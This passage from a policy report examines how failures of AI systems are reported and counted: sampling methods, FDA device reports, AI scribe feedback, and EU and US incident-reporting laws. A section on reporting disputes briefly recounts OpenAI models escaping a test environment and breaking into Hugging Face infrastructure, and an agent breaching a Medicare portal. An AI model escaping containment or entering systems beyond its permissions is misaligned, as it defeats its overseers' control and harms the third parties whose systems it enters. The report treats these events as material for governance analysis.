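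A developer could make occasional participation a condition of its contracts, or pay for the caseworker's day. It could also compare the operators that accept with those that decline, using figures it has for both, such as reports per task. Unlike MedSun's managers, it should keep operators that find nothing. Some operators may undercount if they expect the developer to blame their instructions, which is a reason to have a neutral third party collect the returns and pass on only the totals.

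Rare failures need a different method, because at 20 failures per million tasks, 20,000 checked tasks would contain an average of 0.4 failures. The Datalink had the same problem and used diagnosis codes to narrow 7 million doses to 320 sets of records for doctors to read. Operators could likewise use software to select suspicious conversations for review. If the panel's operators ran a million tasks, the software might select 1,500, and reviewers might confirm failures in 16 of them.

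To estimate how many failures the software misses, operators could add 100 saved cases with known wrong answers to the conversations it screens. If the software selects 80 of them, the 16 confirmed failures suggest a true total of about 20. The total could be higher, because unfamiliar failures may be harder to detect than the saved ones. Reviewers could also check a random sample of the conversations that the software passed over, but even if they found no failures in 3,000 of them, there could still be about 1,000 in the rest.

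Reviewers also reject some correct answers, and when most answers are correct, even a low rate of these false alarms can noticeably inflate the measured failure rate. Suppose 60 of the 20,000 answers are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly reject 0.2% of the correct ones, they will count 48 real failures and 40 false ones, for an apparent rate of 0.44%. A second person could recheck those 88 answers in a day and remove the false ones, as the Datalink's doctors did when they rejected 96 of the 320 possible cases. That leaves 48 failures, or 0.24%. Saved cases can again show what share the reviewers miss.

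Both checks would miss some mistakes. If the caseworkers don't know about the exclusion for disability payments, they will all approve the same wrong answer, and an AI reviewer built on the same model might approve it too. For tasks without a single correct answer, such as summarising a letter, the panel would need a written definition of failure, as the CDC has for myocarditis, and a test of whether reviewers at different operators apply it the same way.

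### Estimating exposure from public data

Researchers outside the companies don't have logs or a panel, and often rely on databases of news stories about AI incidents. A rise in these stories may reflect wider use or more press attention rather than more harm per use.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where these databases can be checked, because California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which collects media accounts. The database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, or at most 0.20 after allowing for delays in news coverage.

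Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of media incidents by the miles driven. The number stayed about level while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, which they take as a sign that the incidents were due to more driving rather than more dangerous cars. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but they could not have checked for it without mileage data.

Most AI products have no public measure of use comparable to mileage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate exposure from partial sources. It estimates how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The paper applies this share to estimates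 of the number of US chatbot users, then uses OpenAI's test results to estimate how many of the conversations went badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The number of harmful responses rose even though each conversation became less likely to contain one. One of the news databases the researchers searched had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025, after they removed duplicates and general articles. Most of those cases involved physical harm, a much narrower category than harmful responses, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

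To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. A simulation gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had grown. The remaining 32% was inconclusive.

The fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. The same estimates of user numbers enter both the harm and the exposure, so they largely cancel out when harm is divided by exposure, leaving the share of undesired responses. The researchers put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. OpenAI measured these shares on deliberately challenging conversations with its own models, and the researchers applied them to all such conversations on every company's chatbot. Random samples of real conversations,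 checked by trained reviewers at each company, would show whether the improvement was as large in ordinary use.

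## What reporting on AI in health care has shown

Many AI products used in medicine already come under the medical device rules. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the FDA had authorised 950 of them by August 2024. Manufacturers and hospitals have the same duty to report on these products as on an infusion pump, so their reports show how well a system designed for hardware works for AI.

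### AI devices in the FDA's database

Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's device database for reports on 823 AI medical devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 594 involved just two products: a BioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patients' samples and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

The paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but its own breakdown doesn't support such a high figure. The four largest of its 20 product types contain 776 reports, or 82%. Reports are concentrated, though. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events involving only 36 of 691 devices.

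This doesn't mean that the other 655 devices work well or that the two leading products are bad. Babic and colleagues suggest that those two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. They also describe a remote patient-monitoring platform with only two reports, both about emergency alerts not reaching the intended staff.

Manufacturers classified 857 of the 943 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, and neither of the relatives who called the company blamed the device. One of the injuries involved software that assesses blood flow to the heart. The software had missed a patient's heart problem, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst.

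Babic and colleagues want someone independent to investigate serious cases before manufacturers report them. That would make the database more accurate, but it would also delay the reports, and the FDA accepts reports based on suspicion so that nobody has to wait for proof. It might be better to file the report first and correct its classification after the investigation.

Reports on AI devices also leave out more information than device reports in general. The event date is missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of all device reports, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Manufacturers often tried to fill the gaps and failed. In one report, DarioHealth noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

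### How many of the reports concern the AI

A report on an AI device may describe a problem unrelated to AI. Babic and colleagues cite an earlier study of reports from 2015 to 2021, which covered 266 events. Only 25 were mainly due to algorithm errors. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184, typically caused by mechanical or electrical faults such as an arm that moved by itself.

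Even fewer reports, 18 of the 266, involved mistakes in using the devices, but 10 of those 18 described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the other 248. Several people had checked their heart with a consumer device during a heart attack and got a normal result. The device could detect only irregular rhythms, so it had not malfunctioned, but at least one person delayed going to hospital because of the result.

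A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found a similarly low share in more recent data. Of at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, at least 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The true share could be higher or lower than 8%. A nurse who sees a wrong reading can't tell whether a sensor or an algorithm produced it, and may not mention software. But some reports that blame the AI are mistaken. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, but declined to explain each case fully, so outsiders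 can't verify its conclusions.

### Failures that the form has no field for

The FDA's form describes one event, usually involving one patient. Many failures of AI devices can be seen only by comparing a large number of patients. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. The device may have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are clearly too high. A doctor who saw only one of the 70 healthy patients could not have known this.

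The table lists this and other failures that Babic and colleagues discuss, with the kind of check that could detect each one.

| Failure | Example | Check that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly calibrated predictions | The device gives everyone an 80% chance, but only 30% have the disease | Compare predictions with later diagnoses |
| Concept drift: the link between patients' data and the correct answer changes | A hospital in California adopts a tool built for patients in New York, whose common illnesses differ | Repeat that comparison at each site and over time |
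| Covariate shift: the mix of patients changes | A glucose monitor trained on obese younger men is used by older men who are not obese | Compare current patients with those in the training data |
| Unstable results | Two patients have similar moles, but the device calls one malignant because the skin around it is paler | Test pairs of similar patients |
| Worse results in one group | Error rates differ by age, sex or race | Calculate error rates for each group |
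| A tool that doesn't help | Doctors find its advice useless and ignore it | Measure how often staff act on the advice |

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use have changed. The updates would also cover performance, including comparisons of similar patients. This would add a form of active surveillance to the reporting system, although the manufacturer would be checking its own product.

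General-purpose models can fail in the same ways. If the benefits adviser made twice as many mistakes in Spanish as in English, each complaint would describe just one wrong answer. A developer could discover the difference from complaints only if each complaint recorded the language used and the developer knew how many questions people asked in each language.

### Devices recalled without any reports

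Because a recall is an independent sign that a device had a problem, researchers can use it to check whether anyone had reported the problem. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until the end of August 2024. They searched the FDA's database for reports and the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for field safety notices.

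Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. Only 14 of the 43 had any report in the FDA's database. For 22, the researchers found neither a report nor a notice.

| Where the researchers found reports or notices | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| FDA database and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| FDA database only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
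| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Manufacturers may have discovered some of the 22 problems through their own testing, or from complaints too minor to report. The researchers searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may also have missed reports that used a different name. Still, anyone who relied on these two public sources would have had no warning about half of the recalled devices.

Devices with a report or notice were much more likely to have been recalled, but that doesn't show how useful the reports were as an early warning. A European notice announces a corrective action, so it is often part of the same response as the recall. The analysis recorded only whether a device had a report or notice by August 2024, and some of these reports and notices may have come after the recall.

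Ren and colleagues found that problems with use were the most common kind among recalled devices, affecting 12 of them. Software problems affected 11 and incorrect output affected 10. Some devices had more than one kind of problem.

### A surgical device before and after AI

The Reuters investigation examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. The device had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The agency has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

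The reports describe injuries to at least 10 patients from late 2021 to November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was inside the patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system or its AI and any of the injuries.

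Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. The increase depends on changes in how often surgeons used the system, how often it failed and what share of failures were reported. If surgeons used the system five times as often after 2021 and were twice as likely to report a problem, reports would have risen tenfold with no change in the failure rate. Reuters does not give the number of operations. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, which would inflate the count.

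Even a proven rise in the failure rate would not show that the AI caused it. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the reported injuries concerned the position of instruments, which a navigation system presumably had to track before it had any AI. The fault could be in the older parts of the system, the new software or how the two work together.

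The reports are still a strong reason to investigate, because the alleged injuries are severe and many follow the same pattern. The manufacturer could learn more by counting operations and comparing failure rates with and without the AI features. It would have to allow for the possibility that surgeons use those features more in difficult operations. An AI developer that adds a feature to its model could make the same comparison from its logs, if those logs record which tasks used the feature.

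### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

It is unclear whether US medical device rules cover AI scribes, which draft the notes of medical appointments. A large US hospital system has nevertheless collected its doctors' comments on one. This is probably the closest observed case of an operator gathering reports about a developer's product.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed doctors' comments on a scribe made by the company Abridge. Using the scribe was optional, and doctors could type a comment in the app about the note from a particular appointment. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and left 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 appointments.

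The researchers used software to group the comments by topic and checked the groups by hand. They removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, such as requests for new features, and grouped the remaining 390 again.

| Subject of the comments | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong drug names, doses or instructions | 72 |
| Missing details about sleep disorders | 67 |
| Wording, misspelled names and wrong pronouns | 61 |
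| Missing parts of discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person, and incorrect past diagnoses | 37 |
| Formatting and material in the wrong section | 34 |
| Missing or disorganised assessments and plans | 32 |
| Missing or invented details in histories and plans | 28 |

These numbers depend as much on which doctors commented as on how the scribe performed. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comments, and one left 151, almost a third of the total. The second-largest group of comments seems to come mainly from a single sleep specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. In its first attempt at sorting the raw comments, the software also set aside 148 as fitting no topic, although they clearly included safety problems.

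The doctors were in an unusually good position to notice mistakes because they had been in the room and knew what the note should contain. They could also comment without leaving the app. Yet 415 doctors never commented, and Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor may correct an error without reporting it.

An audit of other scribes gives a rough idea of how much the comments may have left out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial products on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, which produced 565 notes. Repeated searches found 13,678 possible errors, and a filter for importance reduced these to 5,898. After two AI models tried to refute each of those, 618 remained.

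Fox and colleagues found that 15.4% of the notes they audited omitted something important. If that were also true of the hospital's scribe, about 7,700 of its notes would have had such an omission. Doctors would have reported at most about 5% of them, since the 390 comments cover every kind of error. That is close to the median reporting rate for drug reactions. But the audit used different products and consultations from the hospital's, and the result depends heavily on what counts as an error. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit and between 54% and 86% in others. Fox and colleagues say differences in method alone could explain that gap.

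The audit also found a kind of error that earlier classifications did not cover. In one consultation, a doctor mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received.

### What happened to the comments

Dai and colleagues studied the comments to find out what they contained, and they treat them as signals of a problem rather than a measure of risk. Their longer-term goal is an automated system that would detect such signals as they arise. In their paper on individual reporting, they suggest that the hospital could issue guidelines to clinicians as well as send feedback to the scribe's developer. For example, if the scribe often made mistakes with drugs that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital could tell its doctors to check those instructions while the developer worked on a correction.

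Another scribe, Hyperscribe, which runs inside Canvas Medical's electronic health record, is a clearer example of how individual comments can be used. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes just over 100 comments that clinicians made in about three months of use in late 2025. The project team linked each comment to a record of its investigation and sorted the results into categories.

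Some comments led the team to change the software or its instructions. For example, it changed the instructions so that the scribe would distinguish past drug orders from current ones. In response to other comments, the team asked the clinician what the note should have contained, or explained that the product was working as designed. It recorded requests for new features separately. It also opened longer investigations into complex faults, including one in which data from different patients were mixed and the cause was unclear.

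With this kind of record, any developer that receives reports from operators could see which reports led to a repair and which came from a misunderstanding, and could give the person who reported the problem a specific answer. A scribe company that builds on another firm's model would sometimes have to pass the report on again, to that firm, because it can change its own instructions but not the model.

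### New channels for AI failures in hospitals

Some US health systems have begun to include AI-related events in their existing safety reporting systems. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes ways for staff to flag events that involve AI and for the reports to be collected centrally. Flags make these events easier to find later, but staff can only flag an event if they realise that AI was involved. Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre at the health system MedStar, told the magazine that his organisation's evaluations of AI scribes find multiple errors in each patient encounter.

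ECRI, the non-profit institute that argued in the 1990s for sampling hospitals, has run its own problem reporting network since 1972. In August 2026 it added a way for hospitals and clinicians to report suspected errors by any AI tool used in patient care, whether or not the tool is a regulated device. It also asks for reports of errors caught before they reached a patient. Hospitals' legal duty to report does not cover unregulated tools or near misses.

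Reporting to ECRI is free and confidential. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, so a hospital doesn't have to work out which company is responsible before it reports. If they identify a wider risk, ECRI sends a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators, with advice on reducing the risk. To investigate an omission by an AI scribe, though, ECRI would need a recording or transcript of the appointment as well as the finished note.

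ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI outputs are wrong, and many managers may not use the tools themselves. But if about a third of the people responsible for safety don't know whether they have seen an AI error, a new reporting system will collect only some of the errors.

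## Reporting channels that AI operators and developers have now

ECRI's reporting service is voluntary and covers only health care. In other industries, the closest equivalent to US hospitals' reporting duty is in the European Union's AI Act, which will require organisations that use certain AI systems to report serious incidents to the supplier. This requirement doesn't start until December 2027, and the reports won't necessarily reach the company that trained the model. Most other AI reporting laws require developers to report to authorities, and only about very serious events.

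In the AI Act's terms, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. An operator can be either or both. The developer of a general-purpose model is the provider of that model, but not of the systems that other companies build on it.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
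|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system to its provider, then to any importer or distributor and the authorities | Serious incident | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the authorities | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | August 2026, but with little effect yet |
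| AI Act, article 55 | Developer of a very powerful general-purpose model to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developer to the state | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
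| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a digital product to cybersecurity authorities | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, full notice in 72 | September 2026 |

### What deployers must report in the EU

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

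Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose a city in the EU buys a benefits adviser like the welfare office's from a software company. The Act would probably class the adviser as high-risk, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A lost subsidy is not itself on the Act's list of serious outcomes, but it could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, for instance if counting disability payments amounted to unlawful discrimination. A caseworker could hardly determine that on the day she found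 the error.

The duty to report a risk could cover more cases, because it applies even if no one has been harmed. Unlike a US hospital, the city might therefore have to report a mistake that a clerk corrected the same afternoon. But the city would also have to switch the adviser off, which gives it a reason to decide that the risk is small.

Under the Commission's draft guidance, deployers required to act "immediately" would have to do so within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) says that if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer. A city that bought its AI adviser from a company that has since closed would therefore have to report to the authorities itself.

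Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider's own deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The quoted phrase could refer only to cases where the deployer has taken over the reporting. If it applies more widely, a city that waited ten days to tell the software company would leave the company only five days to report. US device law avoids this problem by starting the manufacturer's 30 days when the manufacturer itself finds out.

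Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. Some developers keep conversations for only 30 days. Even six months might not have been enough for the mother in the benefits example, because the caseworker found the error six months and five days after the conversation.

### Whether the report reaches the model's developer

Articles 26, 72 and 73 do not require anyone to pass an incident report to the developer of the underlying model when the developer is a separate company. The city would report to the software company, and the software company would report to the authorities, investigate, assess the risk and correct its system. Article 72 requires the software company to collect data on how its system performs, including data from deployers, but does not require it to share that data with the developer.

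The gap is wider for an operator that builds its own product, as the welfare office did, because it is both provider and deployer. Its duty to inform the provider then has no practical effect. The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that a company also becomes a provider when it changes the intended purpose of someone else's system in a way that makes the system high-risk. An office that turned a general chatbot into a benefits adviser would then report failures to the authorities, and the model's developer might never hear of them.

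Article 25(4) comes closest to filling the gap. As CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains, it covers any company that supplies a component of a high-risk system, including a model. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The developer therefore has to help the operator, but the operator does not have to tell the developer about failures. The two could add that duty to their agreement, and an operator that has to investigate an incident will often need to ask the developer about it anyway.

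This kind of cooperation has become more enforceable. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* described a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and penalise breaches. The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes breaches of article 25(4) punishable by fines.

A report could also reach the developer through the authorities. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, could then contact the developer, but article 73 does not require it to. By contrast, EU device authorities must pass hospitals' reports on to the manufacturer.

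If the model's developer also provides the system, or belongs to the same group as the provider, the provider usually reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. In these cases, the company that can fix the model already knows about the incident.

Separating the operator from the developer also complicates investigations. Until a provider has told the authorities about an incident, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. But if a separate company runs the model, that company might update or retire it in the meantime without knowing about the incident. An operator could prevent this with an agreement that requires the developer to preserve a model version on request.

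The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals better with faults in components. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. After two initial notices, they send a final report within a month for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They also have to inform affected users. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in someone else's component will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains it. The Act wouldn't help the welfare office, because a wrong answer about a subsidy is not a security flaw, but a similar rule in the AI Act would send the office's report to the developer.

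### Start dates and missing guidance

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 25 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 73 is in another chapter of the Act, most of which took effect on 2 August 2026, so the provider's duty to report is already formally in force. The duty probably has little effect, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply yet.

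Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. If the city started using its adviser in November 2027, it might have no duty to report incidents for more than two and a half years. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change and end the exemption early, but the regulation does not settle this.

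The reporting duty will also be narrower where other EU laws already require reports. Under the AI Act, providers of AI in medical devices will report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the device rules will cover deaths and injuries.

The European Commission was due to issue guidance on article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) that September, with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November. It does not appear to have adopted a final version, so the 24-hour limit for deployers is still only a proposal. Guidance on providers' monitoring plans, including a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the postponed rules take effect.

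### Reports from developers to authorities

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty under article 55 of the AI Act to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports and, like the FDA, does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

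The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which the article does not. Developers that sign this voluntary code agree to send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, but that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

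Developers that sign the code also agree to make it easier for companies that use or modify their models, and for end users, to report serious incidents to them or to the authorities. They agree to look for incidents in sources such as news stories, research papers and incident databases too. These commitments cover only serious incidents, and a developer could meet the reporting commitment with a web form that few operators know about.

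The US state laws do less to bring operators' reports to developers. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it. A developer that never hears about a failure in an operator's product has nothing to report, and the law does not require it to ask operators. The law does require the state to set up a reporting channel for developers and the public, so an operator could report to the state directly. That would help the state more than the developer, unless the state passed the report on.

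These laws also would not cover most failures that operators see. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm involving the most advanced models. The benefits adviser could turn away every eligible family in the county without meeting that definition.

### The Hugging Face dispute

A dispute over an incident at OpenAI shows why these definitions matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

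OpenAI made the incident public and notified the AI Office. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape of this kind has clearly met the definition in any of the three state laws.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta find the requirement unclear, because the break-in did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice supports this reading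 by setting a deadline for reporting them.

The AI Office evidently expected a report, because it judged the one it received insufficient and opened an investigation. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which include how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission evidently could not work out the number of incidents from the reports it had.

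OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

Because the threshold is so uncertain, the number of formal reports would depend as much on how companies interpret the law as on how often their models fail. A cautious company that reported every break-in would seem to have a worse record than one that reported only injuries. The US test for device malfunctions, which is based on the harm a repeat would be likely to cause, would reduce this problem, but people could still disagree about what is likely.

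Fischer and Presta also describe a case in which a developer decided for itself when and how to report. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Medical device rules avoid such delays by setting a deadline and accepting incomplete first reports.

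### Voluntary channels for everyday failures

An operator that finds an ordinary mistake can contact the developer's support desk or, if it is a large customer, its account manager. Support staff may have to divide their attention between such reports, billing questions and feature requests. They probably solve many problems for individual customers, much as sales representatives did for the hospitals in GAO's 1986 survey, but an operator cannot tell whether its report reached the people who train the model. Developers' own apps also have feedback buttons, but the mother in the benefits example used the county's service, so she could not have sent the developer a rating unless the county had built that connection.

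Anthropic and OpenAI also have public issue trackers for their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Unlike with private support, anyone can see that others have had the same problem and add details. But the trackers mostly attract programmers who use those tools, and a welfare office could not post a family's transcript there.

Flaw disclosure programmes invite outsiders to report weaknesses, sometimes for a reward. They grew out of computer security and are poorly suited to ordinary mistakes, such as a model misreading an income rule, which are neither security holes nor ways to misuse the model. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded the content of the model's answers unless that content also affected security, and it directed people with concerns about the model's behaviour to a separate form. Anthropic has paid researchers to find ways around its safeguards.

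Public incident databases cover a wider range of failures. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news stories. Neither is designed to help developers fix their models. A news story about the benefits adviser would probably name the county and describe the family's loss, but omit the technical details needed to reproduce the error. Operators also have little reason to publicise their own failures.

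### What developers tell operators

No major developer appears to publish how many failure reports it receives from operators. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on matters such as government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material, but these do not measure how often their models make mistakes. An operator that wants to know whether others have reported the same fault has to ask the developer or search public forums. In medicine, anyone can search the FDA's public database for reports about a device, though the database has gaps.

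Developers sometimes disclose confirmed faults publicly. They post outages and raised error rates on status pages, which works well for failures that computers can detect, such as requests that return nothing. They occasionally publish a post-mortem about faults in a model's answers, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o episode. In September 2025, Anthropic published one about three infrastructure bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September.

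Anthropic's account shows how reports can help even a developer with direct access to its traffic. The company said it had struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests had not captured the decline users were describing. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic later estimated that one of the bugs had affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

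An operator could use those dates to search its logs for affected answers. But the post-mortem was a public article, not a notice to each affected operator like those in the European device rules, so an operator that missed it might not have known to search.

The AI Act may already require developers to tell operators about some faults. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep up-to-date documentation of each model's capabilities and limitations and give it to companies that build on the model. A confirmed tendency to overlook exceptions in rules could count as a limitation, so the developer might have to add it to the documentation. The operator would still have to notice the change and work out which past answers were wrong.

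## Proposed reporting schemes for AI and the limits of the medical model

Under existing laws, an operator's report of an ordinary mistake seldom reaches the company that trained the model. Several groups of researchers have designed reporting schemes that might change this, borrowing from medicine, aviation and other industries. They agree that testing before release misses some failures, but disagree about who should report, who should receive the reports and how far the law should protect those who report.

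### The main proposals

Gailmard and colleagues propose first requiring reports of only a narrow class of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. The main developers would have to report these events because their staff know most about how their models fail, while operators and end users could report voluntarily. They worry that a broader duty would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same proposal, adds that the government could build the system in stages and might not need to spend heavily or create a new agency.

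*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a new agency that would investigate serious AI incidents much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The proposed reporting system would combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and "citizen reports" from the public under one national standard.

In their paper on individual reporting, Dai and colleagues leave open who should run a scheme. A developer has the most information and can fix the model, but it may define the scheme too narrowly or ignore the results. An operator can change how its own staff use the product and push the developer for a correction. An outside organisation sees little beyond the reports and can't change the product, though it can go to the press or the courts.

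*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working prototype of an online form that lets anyone send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

| Proposal | Who reports | Who receives the reports | Protection for reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gailmard and colleagues | Main developers must report severe events; others may report | Government agencies, existing ones where possible | No punishment for prompt, honest reports unless the company was wilfully negligent |
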